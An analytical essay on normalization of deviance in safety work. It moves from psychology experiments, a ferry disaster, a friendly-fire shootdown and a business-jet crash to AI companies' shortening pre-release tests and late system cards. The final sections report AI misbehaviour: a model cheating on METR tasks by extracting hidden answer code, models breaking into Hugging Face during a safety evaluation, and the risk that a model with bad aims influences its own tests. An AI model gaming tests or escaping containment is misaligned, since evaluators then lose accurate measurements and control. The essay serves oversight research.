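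Using the original test period as the reference also has a drawback. The alarm goes off at the third cut and every later one, eight of the ten in all, and people learn to ignore an alarm that goes off so often. The company could instead reset the reference each time a senior person approves the new period. The alarm would then go off at the third, sixth and ninth cuts. The test period would still end up at 21 days, but somebody would have had to defend the loss three times. However, the reference would now be moving too, only more slowly.

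### The penny jar experiments

The arithmetic explains how a moving comparison can hide a large change, but not whether it fools real people. The best-known experiments on that question seemed to show that it does, but one of the two authors no longer stands by them.

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) gave volunteers a task similar to an auditor's. Each volunteer saw a photograph of a jar holding about $10 in pennies and an estimate of the amount. To approve the estimate, volunteers had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10 percent. They earned 4 percent of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one approval in ten at random and took away $5 if the estimate was too far off. Knowingly approving an estimate of $14 therefore earned at most a few cents on average.

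One group saw accurate estimates for the first ten of 16 rounds, then a sudden jump to about $14. The other group saw estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. From the eleventh round on, both groups saw identical estimates of nearly identical jars, so any difference in their approvals had to come from the earlier rounds.

In the first study, with 76 people, the gradual group approved 52 percent of the inflated estimates and the abrupt group 24 percent. The difference was about 0.86 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Gino and Bazerman then varied the set-up to find out why:

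- In the second study (74 people), volunteers guessed the amount themselves in the last four rounds and earned money if they were accurate. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23, as if the slow climb had changed what people saw in the jar.
- In the third (148 people), some volunteers got a flat fee and so had no financial reason to approve anything. They approved less overall, but the gap remained, at 31 percent against 16.
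- In the fourth (65 people), volunteers earned $1 for each correct verdict. The gradual group still approved 19 percent of the inflated estimates, against 3 percent in the abrupt group.

If these results were sound, they would be close to a laboratory model of normalization of deviance. The volunteers repeatedly judged someone else's work against a stated tolerance, and some of them seemed to sincerely lose sight of it. But in February 2025 Bazerman reported that a direct replication of a representative study had failed to confirm the original results. "I have lost faith in the paper's claims," he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors describe the data behind their joint papers. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The results should not count as evidence about how people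 behave, though the design is still good and someone else could use it.

### Small lies and large bribes

Other researchers have studied gradual change in people's own dishonesty, and their findings conflict. In *The slippery slope*, Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues (2015) ran four multi-round studies and found that people cheated more when the temptation grew step by step. They trace this to moral disengagement, the habit of finding excuses that let people do wrong without feeling bad. A small lie needs only a small excuse, and people can reuse it when the next lie is slightly bigger.

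Big Think quotes the researchers' description of one such experiment. Volunteers solved problems for money and had a chance to cheat. In the first round, cheating earned 25 cents a problem, and half of them cheated. By the final round, it earned $2.50 a problem, and 60 percent cheated. Another group could not cheat in the first two rounds. When they could suddenly cheat for $2.50 a problem, only about 30 percent did.

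The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which researchers prevented cheating by having participants think about risk and possible bad outcomes just before they had a chance to cheat.

Two years later, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues found the opposite in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017). In their first study, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for a contract worth $120,000. Some could bribe the official in charge with a private vacation, which guaranteed them an advantage in the later rounds. Others could first invite the official to a banquet, for a smaller advantage, and then move on to the vacation. The bribes cost the same in total for both groups.

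Jacobs reports in *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* that players were much more likely to offer the vacation when it came up suddenly, with odds 4.82 times higher than on the gradual route. Odds are not probabilities, so if 20 percent of the gradual group had offered the vacation, for example, this ratio would mean about 55 percent in the other group. Three more studies gave similar results, two of them with real money at stake. Players still consistently rated the severe bribe as less moral than the mild one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a "Golden Opportunity" to Bribe Arises, It's Hard to Pass Up*.

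In Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, Köbis and two co-authors suggest that people want to think of themselves as honest and may find it easier to explain away a single lapse than a series of them. In the bribery game, a player who took the gradual route had to bribe an official twice.

Later work has not settled the disagreement. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists gradual change among the factors that may help people make excuses for themselves, but cites only Welsh and colleagues as support. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen?* (December 2025) treats the slippery slope as real and examines whether satisfaction with pay eliminates it. It is safest to conclude that small wrongs sometimes lead to larger ones and sometimes discourage them, and that researchers can't yet predict which will happen.

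This dispute matters less for normalization of deviance than it seems to. The players in the bribery game knew that they were bribing someone, and a second bribe threatened their idea of themselves as decent people. An engineer who believes that a slightly burned O-ring is safe can approve the next one without feeling that threat. The bribery studies are therefore a serious objection to the slippery slope as a general theory of corruption, but only a weak one to Vaughan's account of NASA. For the same reason, the cheating studies give Vaughan only weak support. The near-miss studies are more relevant, because their participants had no wrongdoing to excuse.

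Given the bribery results, a company that watches only for slow drift could overlook a large, sudden departure made when a rival's launch or a big contract makes an exception look unusually attractive. Comparing practice with the original standard would catch both kinds of departure.

### From volunteers to expert teams

Experiments can separate causes that act together in an accident. Nobody can say exactly how much the schedule, the customer and the earlier safe flights each contributed to the loss of Challenger. In one of their experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. If the groups then choose differently, the likely cause is the paragraph rather than deadlines or bosses.

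But volunteers in these experiments mostly work alone, for an hour or so, on an unfamiliar task, for small sums. They have no colleague who remembers why the rule exists, and their careers don't depend on the answer. These differences could make the effect either weaker or stronger in a team. A colleague may insist on the original standard, but colleagues may also make a new practice look settled, as the other cooks did when they told the newcomer that the refrigerator "runs at 7". So even if the effect is real, its size in the laboratory is a poor guide to its size in a safety team.

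Training might protect people. AIHA argues that few people other than safety professionals routinely see near misses as warnings before any harm occurs. If so, the staff who test AI models should be harder to reassure than the executives who read their reports. But NASA's employees and contractors rated the lucky manager much as the students did, and the Thiokol engineers who knew the most about the seals accepted damage to them for years. Neither group consisted mainly of safety specialists, so AIHA's claim could still be true.

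How experts treat near misses also seems to depend on where they work. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Peter Madsen's research on near misses at NASA. When NASA's leaders backed up their talk about safety and emphasized the importance of its projects, staff recorded near misses better and made more use of them. Columbia launched in a period when staff reported few. Because Madsen studied NASA's history rather than running an experiment, something else that changed in the same years could explain the pattern. But unlike the penny jars and the bribery game, his research provides evidence from experts doing their actual jobs.

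## How schedules and divided work shift practice

Each volunteer in the laboratory made decisions about their own task. In a large organization, many people make small decisions that affect the same hazard, and most of them see only their own part. Each department's departure from standard practice can then look harmless to that department, even when the departures together are dangerous.

### Rasmussen's model

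Vaughan's five-step cycle follows one group as it reviews one part. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997) tried to describe everyone's work at once. He pictures everyday work as movement inside a space with three edges. Past the first, the business fails financially; past the second, the workload is more than staff will accept; and past the third, the work is no longer safe.

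Inside these edges people have plenty of freedom, because no instruction can settle every detail of how and when to do a job. They try things out, and Rasmussen compares the small variations to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Two steady pressures tend to move work toward the safety edge. Managers ask for efficiency, which moves work away from financial failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. In the café, the owner saves money by keeping the food and the cook saves effort by no longer phoning, and neither gains anything that day from a stricter rule.

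People notice cost and effort every day, but they may get no warning when they are close to the limit of safe operation. Hazardous systems usually have several layers of defense, so when someone weakens one, nothing happens. How much one department can safely relax its precautions also depends on what other departments have done, and it usually doesn't know what they have done.

Suppose that three departments each maintain one defense, that each defense fails on one day in 100, and that an accident requires all three to fail on the same day. If the failures are independent, an accident happens about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. Now one department cuts a corner, and its defense fails on one day in ten. Accidents should still be about 270 years apart, so the department can honestly call the change tolerable. But if all three departments reason this way, the risk rises a thousandfold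 from its original level, and an accident happens about once in 1,000 days, or less than three years.

Rasmussen's main example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, and the ship carried overloaded trucks and too many passengers. Managers had transferred it to Zeebrugge, where the crew had to dock differently, and pressed the crew to save time. Different people made these choices at different times to save money or time in their own area, and none of them could easily see the combined effect. Rasmussen concludes that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, some other ordinary slip would very likely have caused an accident later.

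The model also casts doubt on some obvious remedies. If a company widens the safety margin, people adapt and use up the extra room. A safety campaign counters the pressure to reduce cost and effort only while it lasts. Rasmussen preferred to show people where the boundary of safe operation is and let them learn to work near it. This is difficult to do, and the model has no units for measuring how close an organization is to that boundary.

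### Habits that no longer fit together

In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, examines how two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people aboard. The units involved had changed their practices locally, and several of the changes were sensible. Snook calls this process practical drift, and the workplace safety magazine ISHN quotes his definition: the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". Units that rarely need each other adapt the procedures to their own work, and each assumes that the others still follow the written version. The mismatch does no harm until the units have to act together.

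Leveson, Allen and Storey describe several such mismatches in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*. Fighters were supposed to sweep the no-fly zone for hostile aircraft before any friendly aircraft entered. The helicopters flew so often to a town just inside the zone that they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots, who believed no friendly helicopters were there.

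The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Staff had presented this to the operation's commander as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. But even on a shared frequency, the fighter pilots would have had to turn off their anti-jamming mode to talk to the helicopters. Their orders listed which aircraft they should do this for, and the helicopters were not on the list.

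Six months before the shootdown, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking radar onto them too often. They asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots, but got new radios only after the shootdown.

Drift does not fully explain what happened. The lead fighter pilot mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones, failed to report the contact to the officer whose approval he needed, and fired within minutes. The task force's commander thought the pilots may have hurried because other fighters would soon arrive and could claim the kill. But the pilots would have had much more reason to hesitate if they had known about the exception.

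### How a doubt disappears on the way up

Structural secrecy can arise within a single chain of command. An invented example from AI testing shows how:

1. A tester gives a new model 20 attempts at breaking into a computer. The test software crashes in eight of them, and the model succeeds in three of the other 12. The company's warning level is a success rate of 30 percent. The tester reports a rate of 25 percent, adds that the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 57 percent, and suggests more runs.
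2. The team leader has 15 such reports to combine and writes "25 percent, below the warning level; some runs invalid".
3. The head of the department needs to fit all the dangerous abilities on one page and writes "Hacking: below the warning level".
4. An executive sees a column of reassuring entries and approves the release.
5. A few months later, the staff who test the next model look up the old result and use "below the warning level" as their starting point.

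The executive could not have read every report in full, so somebody had to summarize. Each summary kept the conclusion but left out some of the reasons to doubt it, much as Marshall reduced Thiokol's briefing on the O-rings to one chart. The last summary presented an uncertain measurement as an established fact, although nobody had lied or hidden anything.

The people at the bottom can be misled too. A tester who hears that the company has released the model may naturally assume that the executive considered the wide range and accepted it. Each is reassured by the other, the tester by the executive's approval and the executive by the tester's result, although they have not discussed the doubt.

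Some doubts are never reported. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, operators had learned to deal with routine faults informally. According to Barkett and colleagues, they did so because the organization could not have treated every fault as a possible crisis. Their workarounds kept the plant running but left no reports for others to learn from.

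### Who has to prove what

A schedule can change how much evidence is enough to release a product. Before a company sets a release date, staff ask whether the product is ready. Once the company has promised it to customers, the release goes ahead unless somebody objects, and that person has to justify the delay.

Suppose a safeguard has passed all ten of its tests. Like ten safe shuttle flights, this record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 percent. A reviewer who requires proof of safety will delay the release because the safeguard might fail one time in four, while a reviewer who requires proof of danger will approve it because the safeguard has not failed a test. The second reviewer also has no reason to order more tests, which would provide the missing data. Thiokol's engineers faced a demand for proof of danger before Challenger's last launch, as did the engineers who asked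 for images of Columbia's wing.

*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) summarizes Heimann's (2005) explanation of why an organization would move from the first standard of proof to the second. A new organization mostly fears doing something unsafe, so it is strict and has few accidents. Because accidents are rare, unnecessary caution then becomes the more noticeable problem, and managers start cutting precautions that seem excessive. They continue until something fails badly.

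Barkett and colleagues believe that competition has already reversed the burden of proof at AI companies, as the launch schedule did at NASA. Competition certainly gives companies a motive, but Barkett and colleagues don't describe a release decision in which this happened, so their claim is a plausible inference from the shuttle case.

### The Gulfstream at Bedford

On the evening of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces on the wings and tail still while the plane is parked. They had skipped the checklist step to release the lock before starting the engines. They also skipped the flight control check that followed, which required moving the controls through their full range and would have revealed the lock immediately.

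The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, recovered a recorder with data on the plane's last 176 takeoffs. The same two pilots had made all of them over nine months. They had done a complete control check before only two takeoffs and a partial one before 16. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Lack Of Pre-Takeoff Control Checks* (2015) lists which takeoffs these were, so it is possible to see how the habit changed:

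| Takeoffs | Complete check | Partial check | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 15–88 | 0 | 5 | 69 |
| 89–176 | 0 | 5 | 83 |

The pilots made at least a partial check before 57 percent of the first 14 takeoffs, but only 6 percent of the rest. The data do not go back far enough to show when the pilots began skipping checks. One of them had been flying this plane for about seven years, so they may have been careless long before the recording started.

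The NTSB called the omissions intentional and habitual, and thought "procedural drift" had probably played a role. When a check never finds anything wrong, pilots may come to see it as less important and stop doing it. The NTSB admitted it had little hard evidence of these pilots' reasons, since both had died.

Nobody else was in a good position to notice the missed checks. In 2014 the two pilots flew the plane only with each other, and one of them was the chief pilot, responsible for making sure crews followed procedure. The company had passed safety audits in 2010 and 2012, but the 2012 auditors did not observe a flight because none was scheduled. The recorder's data showed every missed check, but the company had no program for reviewing it.

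A second defense had also failed without anyone noticing. According to the NTSB's summary of the investigation, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff*, Gulfstream had designed the plane so that pilots could barely move the throttles with the gust lock on. When investigators tested nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times as far as Gulfstream intended. The Federal Aviation Administration had approved the design after reviewing engineering drawings. This resembles Rasmussen's account of defenses that decay unseen, except that this one had been weak from the start. The NTSB did not name schedule pressure as a cause, so the habit probably came more from saving effort than from saving money.

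### Other crews

The NTSB asked the National Business Aviation Association, an industry group, to find out how many other crews skipped the check. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) covers 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft from 2013 to 2015. Crews made only a partial check before 15.6 percent of the flights and no valid check before 2 percent. The Bedford pilots, who made none before 90 percent of their takeoffs, were far outside the norm, but nearly 18 percent of all flights fell short of the manufacturers' requirements.

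Pilots' compliance changed little after the crash. The share of flights with no check fell from 2.8 percent before the accident to 1.5 percent after it, but had risen to 2 percent by December 2015. The final accident report, which explained how seven people had died, was released in September 2015. The overall rate of noncompliance was 17.66 percent up to its release and 17.58 percent in the three months that followed.

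These figures may be too low for the industry as a whole. They come from operators that monitored their flight data. Only about 1 percent of business operators did, and they were probably more careful than most. On the other hand, many of the partial checks would have prevented a crash like the one at Bedford. The gust lock on a G-IV holds all the main control surfaces, so a pilot who fully tests any one of them will discover it. A partial check is riskier when only one surface is jammed.

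### A review of 33 studies

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed research on normalization of deviance across dangerous industries. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 different papers and kept 33, of which 14 were about healthcare. They excluded papers that discussed only the space shuttle. They identified seven recurring themes in the 33 papers, including production pressure, leadership, the design of procedures, and a lack of bad consequences.

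Some examples show how local pressures change practice. Train drivers in one study gradually reinterpreted signals in ways that let them go faster, and on some journeys they routinely drove without ever getting clear of caution signals. Some clinicians disconnected a patient's monitors before an operation ended to free the room sooner. One hospital's online incident reporting system was so slow and awkward that staff did not report common problems.

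Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers, but only three of them discussed people getting used to risk. Eight of the nine papers on the energy and process industries did. The industries may really differ in this, or researchers in each field may have chosen to write about different things.

The review is a good guide to what researchers think, but it provides much weaker evidence about how often normalization happens or what causes it. Its search terms were phrases such as "normalization of deviance", so the search was unlikely to find papers on organizations that had kept to their standards. Thirteen of the 33 papers are conceptual articles, and many of the others reanalyze accidents or legal claims. One person coded all the text, and the team did not formally grade the studies' quality. Sedlar and colleagues say their framework is preliminary and untested. Barkett and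 colleagues therefore overstate the evidence when they cite the review as "consistent evidence" of the same dynamics in every industry it covers.

### Cases that ended in disaster

Rasmussen cites Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge; Vaughan studied Challenger; and the NTSB studied Bedford. People investigated these cases because they ended in disaster. Other organizations may have drifted just as far without an accident, and nobody went through their records. We therefore cannot learn from these cases what share of drifting organizations have a disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own choice of cases.

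Departures from procedure are also so common that investigators will find some almost anywhere they look. The NTSB cites observations of more than 20,000 airline flights between 1996 and 2013. Crews intentionally departed from procedure at least once on 49 percent of them. Even if crews had done so before every crash, departures would be only about twice as common on flights that crashed as on ordinary ones. Finding that a crew broke a rule is therefore weak evidence that rule-breaking caused the accident. A rarer and more specific departure is much better evidence. Crews in the NBAA study completely omitted the control check on only 2 percent of flights, and it is also clear how the check would have prevented the crash at Bedford.

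This objection rules out any estimate of how likely a drifting AI company is to cause a disaster. It weakens the explanation of how drift happens less, because some of the best evidence was recorded before the accidents. Thiokol's engineers had already measured the burned O-rings, and the Gulfstream's recorder had already logged the missed checks. Hindsight could not have changed these records, though it may affect which records investigators choose to read.

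### Useful shortcuts

In *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), the Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel raises a more basic objection, that people who study only failures misunderstand why work usually succeeds. He argues that real conditions never quite match the procedure, so staff constantly adjust what they do, and these adjustments are the main reason things go right. When the same kind of adjustment occasionally goes wrong, investigators call it a violation.

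Rasmussen agrees with much of this. He writes that in practice people never follow rules to the letter, and that even nuclear plant operators repeatedly modify their instructions, often for good reasons. Civil servants can hold an effective strike by doing exactly what the rules require. Sedlar and colleagues also cite a paper on the oil and gas industry, which reports that shortcuts rarely cause serious safety problems and often help a company reach its targets.

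Hollnagel is right that the number of departures is a poor measure of danger, and managers who force staff back to an unworkable rule may make things worse. But adjustments work well because people notice when one has gone wrong and correct it. A nurse who changes the order of a medication round will soon find out if a patient has missed a dose. A pilot who skips the control check sees no problem until a flight when the control lock is on. Informally adjusting safeguards against rare events is therefore a bad idea, because ordinary work provides almost no feedback on them. Even a sensible adjustment can be deadly if people who rely on the old rule never hear about it, as happened with the helicopters in Iraq.

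### Conditions in an AI safety team

AI safety teams have no public equivalent of the Gulfstream's recorder. Barkett and colleagues argue that safety staff, product staff and executives at AI companies have different incentives and information, and they point to safety researchers who resigned publicly and said that products came first. Barkett and colleagues give little detail about how staff pass on findings inside any company. Whether these mechanisms operate in a particular safety team depends on how the company has arranged its work.

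Who sets the release date, and when, affects how much time staff have for safety testing. Tests on the finished model come near the end of the process, so earlier delays reduce the time left for them. Suppose a company plans six weeks for the final stage of training and four for testing, and announces the release date. If training runs two weeks late and the date stays the same, staff lose half their testing time without anyone having decided to shorten it. They must then argue for a delay, probably before they have the results that would justify one. The pressure is weaker if the company announces the date only after the tests are complete.

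A manager responsible for a launch has a reason to prefer good news, and if safety staff report to that manager, he or she also controls their budget and promotions. An extreme case is the chief pilot at Bedford, who was supposed to supervise his own compliance. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff report through a separate chain of command. This would protect them from some of the pressure, but it could make structural secrecy worse, because people in a separate department may hear less about what the product teams are changing. Independent safety staff would still need to see the daily work.

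The last condition is what decision-makers read. An executive cannot tell from a one-line verdict that eight of 20 runs crashed or that the tester wanted more runs. A page that gives the number of valid runs, the range of possible results and any disagreement among staff would take only a few minutes longer to read.

A company may also divide its safeguards among several teams. One trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, another runs software that blocks harmful answers, and a third looks for suspicious accounts. Each team could relax its own safeguard a little because the other two are there. If every team reports separately that its safeguard is in place, the executive cannot see how much the combined protection has weakened.

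## Shorter testing and late safety documents

The evidence on AI companies is less complete than the data from the Gulfstream's recorder. It comes from scattered press reports, remarks in system cards and notes by outside testers, and most of it concerns OpenAI. Testers had months with OpenAI's leading model in early 2023 and often only days by 2025, but the published figures measure different things, and those for 2026 are even vaguer.

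### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

In April 2025, eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the *Financial Times* that they had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and had found concerning abilities only after two months. One person testing o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, said that testing had been more thorough when the technology was less important.

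In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported on an earlier case of rushed testing, before the launch of GPT-4o. Before testing of the model began, OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and invited employees to a party. The preparedness team then fitted its tests into one week. A member of the team said that a week had been enough to complete them but admitted that the timing was "squeezed".

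The team had at least prepared for the short testing period by rehearsing for several weeks and booking human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. This was a real safeguard, because the company could have rejected the new version and still kept its launch date. Afterward, the team member recalled, "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'" OpenAI promised to allow more time in the future.

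Some of the more exact figures on testing time come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests how well AI models can work on their own. METR's 2024 work on OpenAI's o1 models took about ten days, by one outside analyst's count. In February 2025, METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before the release. Its work on o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, took 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card for the two models.

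Conditions then seem to have improved. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that outside testers had much more access to GPT-5 than usual, so they could evaluate it more meaningfully. But The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR had only a limited window with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. In June METR (2026) tested the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not state how long it had. A month later some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

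| Model | Release | Testers | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Several groups | Six months | Jikguard |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Sun Journal |
| o1 models | Late 2024 | METR | About ten days | An outside analyst |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | One week, earlier version | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | Some staff and outside testers | "Just days" | Jikguard |
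| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, earlier versions | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR and others | More access than usual, no number of days | Transformer |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected organizations | METR | "Limited" window, early version | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026, as a limited preview | METR | No number of days, final version | METR |
| Unnamed models | 2026 | Some outside testers | Days instead of weeks | Axios |

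The table's entries cover different kinds of work, so they don't show that testing fell from 180 days to seven. GPT-4's six months cover the work of many people on a model that was still changing. GPT-4o's week covers one team's tests near the end, and METR's 15 days cover one organization's work on two models. The two entries for o3 differ by a factor of two or more, though both are probably accurate for the people they describe. There is no comparable series for Google or xAI, and the only entry for Anthropic has no number. The figures also don't show whether testers had more time in 2026 than in 2025.

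### What a shorter period removes

OpenAI gave GPT-4's testers six months, and they discovered the concerning abilities after about two, which left about four months to respond. If they had been given one week, they would presumably have discovered these abilities after the public did. Other models may not need two months, because GPT-4's testers were doing much of this work for the first time. Once somebody knows what to look for, a later team may be able to repeat the check in an afternoon, so time matters most for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

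Studies that depend on people are the hardest to shorten. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked experts to try their own biological scenarios on GPT-5 and judge how much the model would help a novice. For gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download, OpenAI had outsiders review its method of estimating what an attacker could achieve by training the model further. The review led OpenAI to change the method, but it took several weeks and could not have been done in the one week GPT-4o got for testing.

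Training a model further to test it is also slow. OpenAI had committed to building specialized versions of its models to find out whether someone could adapt them for uses such as biological weapons. The *Financial Times* found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. For o3, OpenAI did test a version trained not to refuse. That test shows what the model already knows, but not what it could do after an attacker trained it on virology data.

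A short test also tends to underestimate a model's abilities, which makes the model look safer than it should. Testers often find that a model failed because a tool broke or the instructions confused it, and they need time to fix the problem and run the task again. METR found so many apparently fixable failures in the o1 models that it could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities in the time it had. It tested o3 "in a relatively short time" with only simple scaffolds and expected more effort to raise the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

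When testing has to start early to meet a launch date, testers may also be given a version that will never be released. A former OpenAI employee called it bad practice to test intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. OpenAI replied that they were nearly identical to the final models. That may sometimes be true, but the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was different from the preview that ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, had tested four months earlier. The difference was clearer for Claude Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI found that the version Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026 was much better at hacking than an earlier internal checkpoint. A team that tests only the checkpoint has to guess how much the model will improve before release.

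Reviewers also need time to analyze test results and act on them. Before GPT-4o's launch, the preparedness team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to do so. Although the launch date was fixed, OpenAI held back some of the model's audio and video features to continue its safety work.

### OpenAI's reply

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Financial Times* that the company had a "good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automating some of its tests let the company shorten the testing period, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

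The o3 system card supports part of this. OpenAI ran o3 on more than 100 hacking challenges, 16 times each. A person would need years to supervise these attempts one by one, but computers can run them in parallel. OpenAI also ran its automated tests throughout training and again on the version it planned to release. If a mid-training test shows that a model is close to a threshold, staff may have months to prepare, even if the final round of tests lasts two days. In that case, the time between the end of training and release is a poor measure of how much testing was done.

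The reply is less convincing for outside testers, who are limited in how many tests they can run at once. Axios reports that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Suppose a tester needs 2,000 runs and the cap allows 100 a day. The work takes 20 days, so a tester with five days will finish a quarter of it, however well automated the tests are. Raising the cap would help this tester as much as extending the testing period.

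Automation also leaves people with more results to interpret. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on these tasks than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. More time might have let testers redesign the tasks, but the model's behavior was a bigger problem than the lack of time.

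Some testers think the debate should focus on earlier stages of development rather than the period before public release. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of the testing company Apollo Research, points out that a capable model with bad aims could cause harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a safety evaluation. A longer final test would not have prevented that and, without better containment, might have given the models more opportunities. This is a good argument for starting tests earlier, but it doesn't justify giving outside testers less time at the end unless they also take part in the earlier tests.

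Companies could settle most of this dispute by publishing a short log with each system card. The log would list the dates of each test, the version tested, the number of valid runs, the hours experts spent, any planned tests left unfinished, and the date of each serious finding. Short tests would be easy to defend if, over many releases, nearly all serious findings came in the first few days, but not if they kept appearing in the sixth week or after release. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case for such records, arguing that outsiders cannot verify companies' safety claims while testing procedures remain opaque.

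### Late and missing system cards

Release dates are public, so delays in publishing safety documents are easier to measure than test periods. But two sets of company commitments on safety disclosure gave no deadline in days. In 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models, defined as those more powerful than any then available. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI joined them in promising to be open about how they tested for severe risks.

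In the spring and summer of 2025, three companies released models without the usual document:

| Model | Public release | Safety document | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | Short model card in mid-April | About three weeks |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | No system card | — |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | Model card dated August 20 | Six weeks |

Google explained that the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was experimental. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 did not need its own system card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI's explanation is stronger. The promise to the White House covered only models beyond the existing frontier, and OpenAI released the more capable o3 with a full system card two days after GPT-4.1. Members of the public were already using Google's model, and calling it experimental did not reduce what they could do with it.

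Both explanations relied on a label that put the model outside the rule. NASA's managers did something similar when they gave the foam strike of October 2002 a lower classification than earlier ones. A company can weaken a standard this way without changing its text, by applying it to fewer models over time. One exemption for a modest model is weak evidence of this, but increasingly capable exempt models or longer "experimental" periods would be a warning sign.

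When a card is late, staff may have finished the tests before release and been slow to write them up, or they may still have been testing while the public used the model. The second problem is much more serious, and outsiders can't tell from the publication date which happened.

Practice in 2026 was better for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In April, Anthropic published a 245-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview even though it had decided against a general release, according to R&D World. In June, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on the day a small group of partners first got access, weeks before the planned general release. Google, by contrast, had treated a model's limited status as a reason to delay publication.

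Outside reports have also tended to arrive sooner. The list of evaluations in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its GPT-4o report to August 2024, nearly three months after the model's launch. METR published its reports on o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the day of release. It does not always publish this quickly, and the developer is not always responsible for the delay. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may measure a model late or skip it because its own capacity is limited.

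A system card published on time may still change later. In April 2026, a year after o3's release, OpenAI added a section to its card with new tests of whether a monitor could detect bad behavior by reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI dated the addition, so readers can tell that nobody relied on these results when o3 came out. Without the date, readers would get too favorable a picture of what the company knew at release.

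### Admissions of haste and unfinished work

Developers occasionally disclose time pressure themselves. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software for testing it and to analyze the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could influence the tests meant to measure it. This shortcut is more troubling than finishing three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024, because it could affect the accuracy of every later result. However, outsiders know about it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

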